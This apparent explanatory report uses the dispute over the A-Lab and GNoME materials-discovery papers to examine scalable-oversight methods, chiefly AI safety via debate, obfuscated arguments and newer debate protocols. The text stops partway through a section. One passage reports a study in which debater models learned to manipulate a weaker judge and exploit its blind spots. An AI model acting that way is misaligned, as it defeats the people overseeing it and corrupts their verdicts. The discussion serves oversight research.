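# The critiques of A-Lab and GNoME as informal tests of debate and sandwiching

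## The two 2023 papers and the chemistry behind the dispute

On 29 November 2023 the journal *Nature* published two papers on finding new inorganic materials with artificial intelligence. Inorganic materials include salts, oxides, ceramics and most of the compounds in batteries and computer chips. One paper, from Google DeepMind, described GNoME, a family of neural networks that predicts which crystals could exist. The other, from a group in Berkeley, California, described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tries to make predicted crystals. Both teams claimed large numbers of new materials, and outside chemists soon disputed both claims in public. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had made no new materials. *Nature* published a correction to the A-Lab paper in January 2026.

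Referees, editors, reporters and ordinary readers all had to take some view of the dispute, though few of them could read a diffraction pattern. How did people who could not check the chemistry decide whom to believe? And what does their experience suggest about overseeing AI systems whose work the overseers cannot fully check?

Researchers in AI safety study that problem under the name scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI output that people could not evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined scalable oversight as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The second definition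 is closer to the position of a newspaper reader faced with a list of 41 crystals. *Confirmation bias* (2025) counts debate and sandwiching among the proposed methods. In debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In sandwiching, non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model score the result. The methods remain largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using them in production. The situation they address is already common, however, because the overseer of a deployed model is often just a person deciding whether to accept its answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes.

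No published work appears to treat the GNoME and A-Lab episode as a debate or a sandwiching experiment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) comes closest, using A-Lab as a worked example of narrowing a claim to what its evidence supports. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly separates computed candidates from executed syntheses and confirmed identities. Neither work examines how outsiders chose between the two sides. The comparison with debate and sandwiching is therefore an analogy that this report tests. It is imperfect because nobody designed the episode as an experiment and the people arguing were human scientists.

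### What the two teams claimed

GNoME's headline number depends on a technical sense of "stable". Suppose someone proposes a crystal made of sodium, potassium and chlorine. It counts as stable only if its energy is lower than that of the same atoms arranged as any other set of known crystals, such as separate grains of sodium chloride (table salt) and potassium chloride. Plotting energy against composition and joining the lowest points gives a boundary called the convex hull. Only crystals above the hull can lower their energy by breaking up into their neighbours. The energies are calculated for absolute zero using density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the energy of an arrangement of atoms from quantum mechanics.

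GNoME's networks start from known crystals and swap elements in them, or start from a chemical formula and try random arrangements. They estimate the energy of each candidate and pass the promising ones to DFT, whose results become new training data. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent when the networks had a structure to work from, and from under 3 per cent to 33 per cent when they had only a formula. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million structures below the convex hull drawn from earlier databases. Many of those structures competed with one another, and 381,000 new entries were left on the hull once the team redrew it. This raised the number of computationally stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000.

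Nearly all of these were predictions. As physical evidence, Merchant and colleagues pointed to 736 structures that matched crystals other laboratories had made independently. The matches are good evidence that the method can find crystals that exist, but they cover fewer than one in 500 of the stable set. They are hardly a random sample, because chemists had chosen to make those compounds. The team also recomputed some results with a more accurate version of DFT, which still predicted that 84 per cent of the two- and three-element crystals were stable, but this only checked one calculation against another.

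Merchant and Cubuk (2023) made stronger claims in the company's public announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*. They counted all 2.2 million structures as discoveries, likened them to almost eight centuries of accumulated knowledge, and wrote that the Berkeley laboratory had synthesized more than 41 new materials.

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71 per cent) in 17 days. They started with entries marked "theoretical" that lay on or very near the convex hull in the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. They then removed any composition found in a text-mined collection of more than 24,000 publications or in a standard handbook. This left 432 candidates,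 of which 146 were expected to be stable in air, and the team picked the 58 for which it could readily get starting powders.

For each target, machine-learning models proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published ones. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them in box furnaces, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan. A model then identified the crystals in the powder, and an automated fitting procedure checked the identification and estimated the amount of each. People looked at the data when the automated fit was poor. If less than half of the product was the target, another algorithm chose a new recipe. A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and 37 per cent of them produced their target.

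The researchers then reground and reheated some of the failed samples by hand and made two more compounds, which raised the total to 43 of 58, or 74 per cent. By the team's own classification, seven of the 43 samples contained less than half of the intended compound by weight. The team later excluded three targets whose computed stability it had come to doubt, which raised the rate to 43 of 55, or 78 per cent. Leeman and colleagues mistook this figure for the rate with human help. The mistake does not affect their chemistry, but it is one of the few points in the exchange that a reader with no chemistry can check.

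### Table salt, ordered and disordered

In a crystal of table salt, sodium and chloride ions alternate in three directions, like a chessboard extended upwards. The crystal consists of copies of one small cube, the unit cell. Many other compounds, including magnesium oxide, share this arrangement, called the rock-salt structure. The symmetry of a crystal is the set of shifts, rotations and reflections that leave it looking the same. In pure salt, all sodium positions are equivalent under these operations.

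Potassium chloride has the same structure as sodium chloride, with a slightly larger cell. The two salts can form a single crystal, called a solid solution, in which potassium ions occupy some of the sodium positions. The proportion can vary continuously, so chemists write Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, where x is any number from 0 to 1. If the potassium ions land on the metal positions at random, the crystal has compositional disorder. As a statistical shorthand, crystallographers describe each metal position as holding, say, three quarters of a sodium ion and one quarter of a potassium ion. In that description, all the metal positions are still equivalent, and the crystal has the same symmetry as pure sodium chloride.

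With the same proportions, three sodium ions to one potassium, the potassium ions could instead sit only at the corners of each cube and the sodium ions at the centres of its faces. Some of the shifts that left pure salt unchanged would then move potassium ions onto sodium sites, so the symmetry would be lower. The formula Na₃KCl₄ describes both the ordered crystal and the disordered one.

A DFT calculation needs a whole atom in every position and cannot represent three quarters of a sodium ion, so the Materials Project contains no compositionally disordered compounds. A program that searches for unreported crystals can therefore propose ordered Na₃KCl₄ as new, even though chemists have been making the disordered version for years.

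### What a diffraction pattern shows

Chemists usually use powder X-ray diffraction to find out which version is in the crucible. X-rays scattered by the regularly spaced layers of atoms in the powder reinforce one another at particular angles, and the instrument records a peak at each of these angles. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms occupy which positions in it.

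A mixture of sodium chloride grains and potassium chloride grains would give both sets of peaks. A solid solution gives a single set, shifted to somewhere between the two. By a rule of thumb called Vegard's law, the cell size changes linearly with composition, so the shift can be used to estimate how much potassium went in. The ordered crystal would give much the same pattern as the solid solution, plus extra peaks that the solid solution's higher symmetry cancels out.

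One of A-Lab's two hand-finished compounds closely resembles this example, with magnesium and nickel as the two metals and oxygen in place of chlorine. The Materials Project predicted an ordered Mg₃NiO₄, which should give an extra peak at about 21 degrees. Leeman and colleagues found no such peak in the published pattern. They also noted that the reported cell edge, 4.203 ångströms, is about a quarter of the way from that of magnesium oxide (4.214) to that of nickel oxide (4.172), as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. The sample was very probably a member of a solid-solution series that chemists have studied for many years.

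X-ray diffraction cannot always distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. How strongly an ion scatters X-rays depends on how many electrons it has. Sodium and potassium ions have 10 and 18, so order between them would be easy to see. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter almost equally. For one of A-Lab's targets, a lead oxide containing both, the simulated patterns of the predicted ordered crystal and a known disordered one are nearly identical, so a powder pattern alone cannot show which one the robots made. Chemical analysis does not help much, since the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same amounts. It also gives only an average over the sample, so equal parts of separate sodium chloride and potassium chloride would give the same result as a half-and-half solid solution.

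Rietveld refinement is the standard way to extract more information from a pattern. The analyst supplies a structural model, which lists the crystals thought to be in the powder and where their atoms sit. Software calculates the pattern that the model would produce and adjusts the cell sizes, the proportions of each crystal and other parameters until the calculated curve matches the measured one as closely as possible. In A-Lab, an algorithm trained by trial and error chose which parameters to adjust at each step.

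Refinement cannot identify a crystal that the analyst left out. If an analyst fits only the ordered Na₃KCl₄ to the pattern of an ordinary solid solution, most of the peaks will line up because the two crystals share most of their peaks. A model with lower symmetry also has more parameters to adjust, which tends to improve the fit whether or not the model is right. Leeman and colleagues therefore ask analysts to prefer the more symmetrical model when two fits are about equally good, and to test whether known materials, including unreacted starting powders, could account for the pattern before concluding that the sample contains a new material. They also warn that even an excellent fit does not guarantee the correct structure.

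### What counts as new

The main record of known inorganic crystals is the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which has about 200,000 entries, some of them duplicates. It is incomplete, and disordered compounds are especially likely to be missing. So a compound's absence from the ICSD is weak evidence that it is new, and weakest for disordered compounds, the kind at issue here.

A complete database would not settle the matter either, because chemists do not agree on when two samples are the same material. They may disagree, for example, on whether a solid solution with x = 0.1 is a different material from one with x = 0.2. Silicon with a trace of impurity gives almost the same diffraction pattern as pure silicon but conducts electricity very differently. Leeman and colleagues think the answer depends on the field and the purpose, and they want any claim of a new material to state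 how it differs from known ones.

The A-Lab team's own usage shifted. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues wrote that all the targets were new to the lab, meaning absent from the data that had trained its recipe algorithms, and in the same sentence that 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports to the best of their knowledge. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, later explained that they had intended "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". That explanation fits the first half of the 2023 sentence and is hard to square with the second. At least five senses of the word were in use:

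| Meaning of "new" | What would settle it | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| On the convex hull and absent from earlier databases | A calculation | Merchant and colleagues, for 381,000 crystals |
| Marked "theoretical", so absent from the ICSD | A database search | Szymanski and colleagues, in choosing targets |
| Never made before | A search of the literature | Szymanski and colleagues, for 52 of 58 targets |
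| Different in structure or composition from every known material | Measurements that rule out the known materials | Leeman and colleagues |
| Absent from the system's training data | A check of the training data | Szymanski and colleagues, in the correction |

The meaning of "material" is also disputed. According to The Stack, a technology news site, two critics of GNoME, Cheetham and Seshadri, argued that the 384,870 compositions in its public database "cannot yet be regarded as materials" because nobody had shown that they do anything useful. By that standard, a crystal could be stable, previously unreported and correctly identified and still not count as a material.

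Whether a sample counts as new can depend on which of these senses is used. A-Lab's magnesium nickel oxide passed the team's database screen and was new to its algorithms. If Leeman and colleagues are right about the missing peak, it was also an old and well-studied solid solution. A referee judging by the database screen and a chemist judging by the literature could therefore agree about every peak in the pattern and still disagree about whether the material was new.

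## Debate as a method for checking claims a judge cannot check alone

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge. People can often judge work they could not have done themselves. For example, someone who cannot do a backflip can see whether a robot has done one. But some answers are too hard even to judge, because they may contain a flaw the judge would never notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong in a way the judge would miss. In a debate, the two systems keep answering each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the judge to decide.

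The protocol has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (a zero-sum reward), and training pushes each debater to win as often as possible.

Nobody assigns a debater to the wrong side, and both may give the same answer, but the interesting case is when their answers conflict. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing". A debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, and a debater who switches to a better answer loses. After training, the system answers questions without a debate.

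Debate works better when the debaters must commit to an answer at the start. In a first test, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels that the debaters revealed. The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when it did not.

### From a large claim to one checkable step

Suppose a company has 1,024 receipts and the question is how much it spent last year. The judge can read a receipt and add two numbers, but doesn't have time to read every receipt. Alice says £500,000. Bob says £499,100, because Alice has entered a £100 receipt as £1,000.

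Alice now has to split her total. She says the first 512 receipts come to £240,000 and the other 512 to £260,000. The judge confirms that these add up to £500,000. Bob accepts the first figure and disputes the second, so Alice splits the second half into two lots of 256, and Bob again says which figure is wrong. After ten splits, the judge has done ten additions and needs to read only one receipt. Alice says it is for £1,000, but the judge sees that it is for £100, so Bob wins.

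Alice could not have hidden the error by moving it to a different part of the sum. Each pair of figures she gives must add up to a figure she has already given, so if the earlier figure is false, at least one of the pair is false too, and Bob can point to it.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large number. Alice gives the count for the whole range and for half of it, and Bob says which half is wrong. They repeat this on that half until they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which a computer can check quickly. If the large number has a hundred digits, this takes only about 330 rounds.

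The debate should continue until one side concedes because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure earlier. In another of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements would have felt confident and might have been wrong.

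### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It is in NP if a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time when given the right evidence. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

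If the judge is a polynomial-time program instead of a human, it can answer the questions in P on its own. With evidence from one debater, it can answer those in NP. If a second debater can reply to the evidence, the program can answer some questions that seem to be outside NP, and each further round lets it answer more. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players can answer every question in PSPACE.

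Stated precisely, for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge H and a polynomial number n of statements such that the answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ₋₁ : H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

Alice, arguing for "yes", chooses the statements marked ∃ ("there exists"), and Bob chooses those marked ∀ ("for every"). The formula means that Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge accepts her case whatever Bob says. The answer is therefore "yes" exactly when Alice can force a win. The proof takes two lines because, by a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE has this form.

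A judge can settle a debate by reading very little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of the exchange a judge has to read. In their method, Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to the one step he says is wrong. For a computation with a million logic gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to find the gate Bob is pointing to and three more to check it. They proved that the problems efficient debates can settle are essentially the same ones a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

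Both results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a bad move. Irving and colleagues call the link between their theorem and real debates an analogy, and leave the question of whether debate works with people and actual AI systems to experiments.

### Five conditions

Debate can lead a real judge to the truth only if roughly the following conditions hold. Irving and colleagues discuss most of them, though not as a list.

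1. Both debaters know the subject and see the same evidence. Bob can find the misread receipt only if he has the receipts. The judge also has to be able to trust the evidence that the debaters reveal. Two people cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

2. Each debater must answer the other. If Alice could refuse to split her total, or talk about the company's excellent reputation for bookkeeping, the judge would never get as far as the receipt.

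3. The debaters can narrow the dispute to a checkable step, a small claim that the judge can verify directly. This is harder than it sounds in a technical field. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729 and the judge does not know what most of the words in the lemma mean.

4. A lie is harder to defend than to refute. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, and say that whether it is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. Where it is false, rewarding the winner rewards lying.

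5. The judge decides on the arguments. People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges and a majority vote, or picking people who do well on tests of reasoning.

The theorem's setup satisfies all five conditions. Its debaters are all-powerful and must move when their turn comes, and its judge is a program with no prior opinions. In practice, the fourth and fifth conditions look the most doubtful. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weaker model judged stronger ones on mathematics. Convincing the judge of a correct solution appeared considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. The researchers came to think that debaters will learn to manipulate the judge by default unless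 the rules restrict them.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the receipts example, Bob knew which receipt Alice had misread. Suppose instead that he has seen only the company's bank statement, which differs from Alice's total by £900. He is certain that her total is wrong, but when she splits it he cannot say which half contains the mistake. If he guesses at every split, he reaches the misread receipt on average once in 1,024 debates. Alice may not know where the mistake is either. This is an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a flaw that neither the judge nor the opponent can find in a reasonable time.

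Bob could read all 1,024 receipts himself, but in some problems no amount of diligence would help. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test tells both debaters that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors, and a widely used form of encryption depends on this. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but to say which one he would have to break the encryption.

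The judge also cannot adopt a rule of siding with the doubter. An honest Bob might say "one of these steps is wrong, but I cannot tell you which", and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is sound. The judge could rarely distinguish the two by checking one step, because that step would almost certainly be correct even in the flawed argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions and found that the dishonest side could often build long arguments whose flaw the honest side could not locate.

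The debaters assumed in 2018 were all-powerful, so they would find the factor. For debaters with limited computing power, the fourth condition fails, even if both know the subject and answer every challenge. Theoretical work since then has mostly aimed to recover some of the original result for such debaters.

### Theoretical replies

The first reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), requires the debaters to set out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. Alice lists all 1,024 amounts, Bob compares each one with its receipt, and the judge looks at the one Bob picks. Under these rules, the debater with the correct answer always has the higher expected reward, even with a fixed limit on computing time, and the judge may need to rule on only one step.

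This works as long as somebody can write the argument out. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a computation that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when written out in steps a person can follow. A programmer, for example, would have to document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Expanding only the disputed part, as Alice did with the receipts, saves work but brings back the problem of obfuscation.

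In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, says how probable each of them is instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and they continue with that claim. At the end the judge rules on a claim small enough to check. Alice earns a reward only if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is proportional to the size of the error.

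Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. Bob wins when neither debater can locate a flaw, because Alice earns almost nothing if she cannot find a place where he is badly wrong.

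An honest Alice can lose under this protocol because Bob can slightly lower the probability of every claim in a sound argument, and if the conclusion depends on all of them, the small doubts add up. So the protocol guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that a majority do so is stable with ρ = 4, since at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. The company's total is about as unstable as an argument can be, because one misread receipt makes it wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some true claims that rest on unstable arguments, since it cannot distinguish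 sound unstable arguments from unsound ones. They suggest that mathematical proofs may need a separate method, such as checking by computer.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It establishes only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof's procedure for constructing him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find him another way. The bound on how much computing he needs contains a factor that exceeds a billion if Alice splits each claim into ten. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the theorem's first version.

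Li and Xun then worked with Chen and Brown-Cohen on *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. When Alice splits a claim, Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of the smaller claims to pursue. He picks the claim at random, with odds he calculates from the structure of the argument.

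Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published papers support some claim, and names 66 that she says do. If there is in fact no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. A paper drawn at random from the 66 has about a one in four chance of being one of these, and ten draws would find at least one about 19 times in 20. Bob does not need to know beforehand which papers are bad. If Alice instead names only 50 papers, a single bad one makes her wrong, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules he can object that the claim is too delicate to judge this way.

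The guarantee now covers each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. If the argument goes through d rounds of splitting, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so the judge has to run roughly ρᵈ debates to be confident. This greatly reduces the judge's work for the papers. For the receipts, where ρ is 2 and d is 10, the judge needs about 1,024 debates, which is no better than reading every receipt.

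Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better as long as the judge is a black box that the debaters can question but not inspect. They doubt that anyone could read the "code" behind human judgment, but leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way would help. They also describe a protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) that has no opponent. One version applies to computations that still give the right result when a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong, but the computation has to be fixed in advance.

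### Judges who make mistakes

Nearly all of this theory assumes that the judge answers any small enough question correctly. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person carries out the checks and may make mistakes. Its guarantees therefore depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check. Anyone applying the method would have to estimate both rates.

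A few wrong verdicts by the judge may cause many errors if debaters learn from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses a series of debates in which the debaters do not know at the start what the judge will accept as proof. In some problems, a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d wrong predictions, but k wrong verdicts lead to a number of wrong predictions at least proportional to d × k. In the standard setting, where a learner sees the labels directly and some of them are wrong, the learner's error rate eventually settles at the rate of wrong labels, but in a debate it may never do so.

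Lechner and colleagues also found cases in which two opposed debaters never learn the right answers, but two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating Bob still raises objections, but he chooses ones that help the judge reach the correct conclusion. So even in theory, a zero-sum reward is not always best.

Their more general complaint is that debate theory has concentrated on the wrong advantage. The theorems assume that the debaters can compute things the judge cannot, but Lechner and colleagues think a capable AI system is more likely to be ahead because it has learned facts about the world that people have not. A crystallographer's advantage over a newspaper reader is also mostly knowledge. A computer can easily do the arithmetic in a diffraction pattern, but the reader lacks the crystallographer's years of learning which compounds chemists have already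 made.

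## The A-Lab exchange compared with the rules of debate

The argument over A-Lab was broadly a debate. One group of chemists claimed 43 new materials, another said there were none, and the judges knew less than either group. But nobody had agreed on any rules, and the two groups rarely addressed the same audience at the same time.

### The exchange, move by move

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, objected first, posting technical criticisms on X within days of the paper's publication. He also wrote to *Nature*, and the technology news site VentureBeat quoted from his letter in early December. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, contacted him after his posts and proposed a more complete analysis. The two became corresponding authors on the critique by Leeman and colleagues. Gerbrand Ceder, who had led the A-Lab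 project with Yan Zeng, replied for the Berkeley group.

| Date | Move | Venue and audience | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | The A-Lab team claims 41 new materials, plus two finished by hand | *Nature*: scientists, and the public through the press | A diffraction plot, a fit and a structure file for each product |
| Within days | Palgrave says that many fits are wrong and some compounds are already known | X: anyone | Examples from the published plots |
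| By early December | Palgrave makes the same case in a letter | *Nature*: its editors | More examples |
| December 2023 | Ceder replies | LinkedIn: its users | Additional data on the products |
| December 2023 | Palgrave and Schoop comment on the reply | Social media: anyone | The promise of a full re-analysis |
| January 2024 | Leeman and colleagues post a preprint | ChemRxiv: chemists, before peer review | An analysis of all 43 products |
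| 7 March 2024 | Leeman and colleagues publish the paper | *PRX Energy*: physicists and chemists, after peer review | The same analysis, with alternative fits for 11 products |

Palgrave's first objections were mostly about the fits. He told VentureBeat that some of the models were "not even a little bit close" to the measurements. The critics' main argument was about compositional disorder. They set it out compound by compound in the preprint, after Ceder had replied.

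Ceder's post included new data, which VentureBeat described as evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. He conceded that a person could do a better refinement of the samples, but wrote that the team had aimed to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

The new data could settle only part of the dispute, because chemical analysis cannot detect ordering, though it could help in other cases. Three of the claimed products are phosphates containing calcium and a second metal. A calcium-nickel phosphate, for instance, should give almost the same diffraction pattern as a known phosphate with nickel alone. Leeman and colleagues say that determining whether calcium entered these crystals requires compositional data or better diffraction measurements.

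The restated aim does not answer Palgrave. Showing what an autonomous laboratory can achieve requires showing what it made, and the team's evidence for that was the refinements that Ceder had just conceded a person could improve. His group also argued in *Nature*'s news pages that A-Lab offers a quick way to prove that a substance can be made, after which human chemists can study it properly. Leeman and colleagues replied that the data do not prove this, because in at least 40 of the 43 cases a chemist could read them as evidence that the synthesis had failed.

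### Four kinds of error

Leeman and colleagues sorted their objections to the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes into four types:

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 | The critics' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit | 18 | The calculated pattern often misses strong peaks, so it cannot establish what the sample is or how pure it is |
| Changed structure file | 8 | The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted |
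| No evidence of atomic ordering | 24 | The target is an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and the team gives no evidence of the order |
| Already reported | 3 | Other chemists had already published the compound |

Thirty-five of the 36 have at least one of these errors, and many have two or three. For 13 compounds the only objection is the lack of evidence for ordering, and for seven it is the poor fit.

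The one compound without an error, the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, isn't new either, since mineralogists described it in 2023 as the natural mineral crocobelonite. The critics think A-Lab probably also made its silver manganese oxide and its yttrium indium gallium oxide, though the fits are too poor to be sure. Publications between 2021 and 2023 had reported all three. The critics therefore put the success rate at 3 out of 58, or 5 per cent, if recently reported compounds count as successes, and at zero if they don't. They accept that predicting a compound before anyone reports it is a success for the prediction method, but A-Lab made these compounds after others had reported them.

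The critics' table marks a different set of three compounds as already reported. It leaves out the calcium iron phosphate and includes a magnesium titanium phosphate that chemists reported in 1993. The mismatch is confusing, but it does not change the conclusion about any compound.

Szymanski and colleagues had disclosed the changes to the structure files, writing that where they suspected disorder, they had refined the pattern with a disordered version of the target. So they knew that some of their products might be disordered, which is hard to reconcile with Palgrave's remark to Chemistry World that the team "couldn't deal with" disorder. The critique itself makes the narrower point that the team, having switched to a disordered structure, should have checked whether that structure was already known, and that in most cases it was. For a magnesium copper phosphate, checking the ICSD would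 not have helped, because it lacks the disordered version, but chemists had described that version in a 1990 paper.

### Three worked examples

The magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄ is the critics' clearest case. In the predicted ordered crystal, layers containing both metals alternate with layers of magnesium alone, so the arrangement repeats only after a whole cell edge, d = 4.203 ångströms. X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers a distance d apart at an angle θ given by

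sin θ = λ / 2d.

Laboratory instruments usually use X-rays from copper, with a wavelength of 1.541 ångströms. That gives sin θ = 0.183 and θ = 10.6 degrees. Diffraction plots show twice this angle, so the peak should appear at about 21.1 degrees. In a disordered crystal every layer has the same average composition, so the reflections from the layers halfway up each cell cancel this peak, and the first peak appears at about 37 degrees. The published pattern has no peak at 21.1 degrees.

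Leeman and colleagues then used the cell edge to estimate the composition. By Vegard's law, the share of nickel among the metal atoms is

(4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.0109 / 0.0422 ≈ 0.26.

This is close to the one in four in the recipe. The calculation supports the A-Lab team on composition but doesn't show whether the crystal is ordered, because an ordered crystal could have much the same cell edge. The missing peak is the evidence against order. The team's own structure file also has magnesium and nickel sharing positions at random, although the paper claimed the ordered structure. The critics concluded that the sample was an ordinary solid solution, but added that another recipe might produce the ordered crystal.

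The magnesium manganese nickel oxide Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ is less clear-cut. A 1995 paper reported a compound with this composition in which magnesium and nickel share positions at random. Both the ordered and the disordered versions have a peak at 18.4 degrees, which should reach 59 per cent of the height of the tallest peak if the metals are ordered and 33 per cent if they are not. A-Lab's model of the ordered crystal greatly overestimates this peak, and the critics take that as clear evidence against ordering.

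A defender could reply that the low peak at 18.4 degrees is due to impurities, which the sample probably contains. The critics say that simple oxides such as nickel oxide have strong peaks in some of the same places as the target. If one of these adds to the tallest peak, the peak at 18.4 degrees will look too low relative to it, even in an ordered crystal. It would take a lot of impurity to bring 59 per cent down to 33, because the tallest peak would have to rise by nearly 80 per cent. But the critics' own alternative fit consists entirely of nickel oxide and a nickel manganese oxide. It contains no Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, ordered or disordered, and no magnesium, although magnesium was in the recipe. The critics suggest that the magnesium may be spread among the phases. Their fit is plausible, but two experts could argue about it for several more rounds.

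More rounds of debate would not settle the dispute over the lead tin antimony oxide Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, at least while the only evidence is the powder pattern, because the ordered and disordered versions have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the data well with some tin oxide and the disordered compound, which chemists had reported in 1986. That fit does not rule out the ordered crystal, so the outcome depends on what each side has to prove.

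The critics put the burden of proof on the A-Lab team by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation, here a known compound over an unknown one. Chemists have already made the disordered compound, and nobody has shown that the ordered one exists. The prediction that the ordered crystal is stable applies at absolute zero, but A-Lab heated its powders in a furnace, and heat favours random mixing. The critics' rule would also reject a real ordered crystal whenever X-rays cannot reveal the order. That drawback would be acceptable to anyone keeping a list of discoveries, since wrongly listing a known compound defeats the purpose of the list.

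But the rule does not support every claim the critics make. The tin compound's pattern supports the claim that the team has not shown the compound to be new, but not the claim that it is not new. Leeman and colleagues move between the two claims. They conclude overall that A-Lab discovered no new materials, but for individual compounds they usually write that the known one is more likely. In this case, the known compound is a relative of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used and that was later lost and rediscovered several times, in the critics' words "most recently by A-lab".

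### Condition 1: both sides know the subject and see the same evidence

Both sides had relevant expertise. Palgrave has worked in X-ray crystallography for decades, according to VentureBeat, and Ceder heads the group that designed A-Lab.

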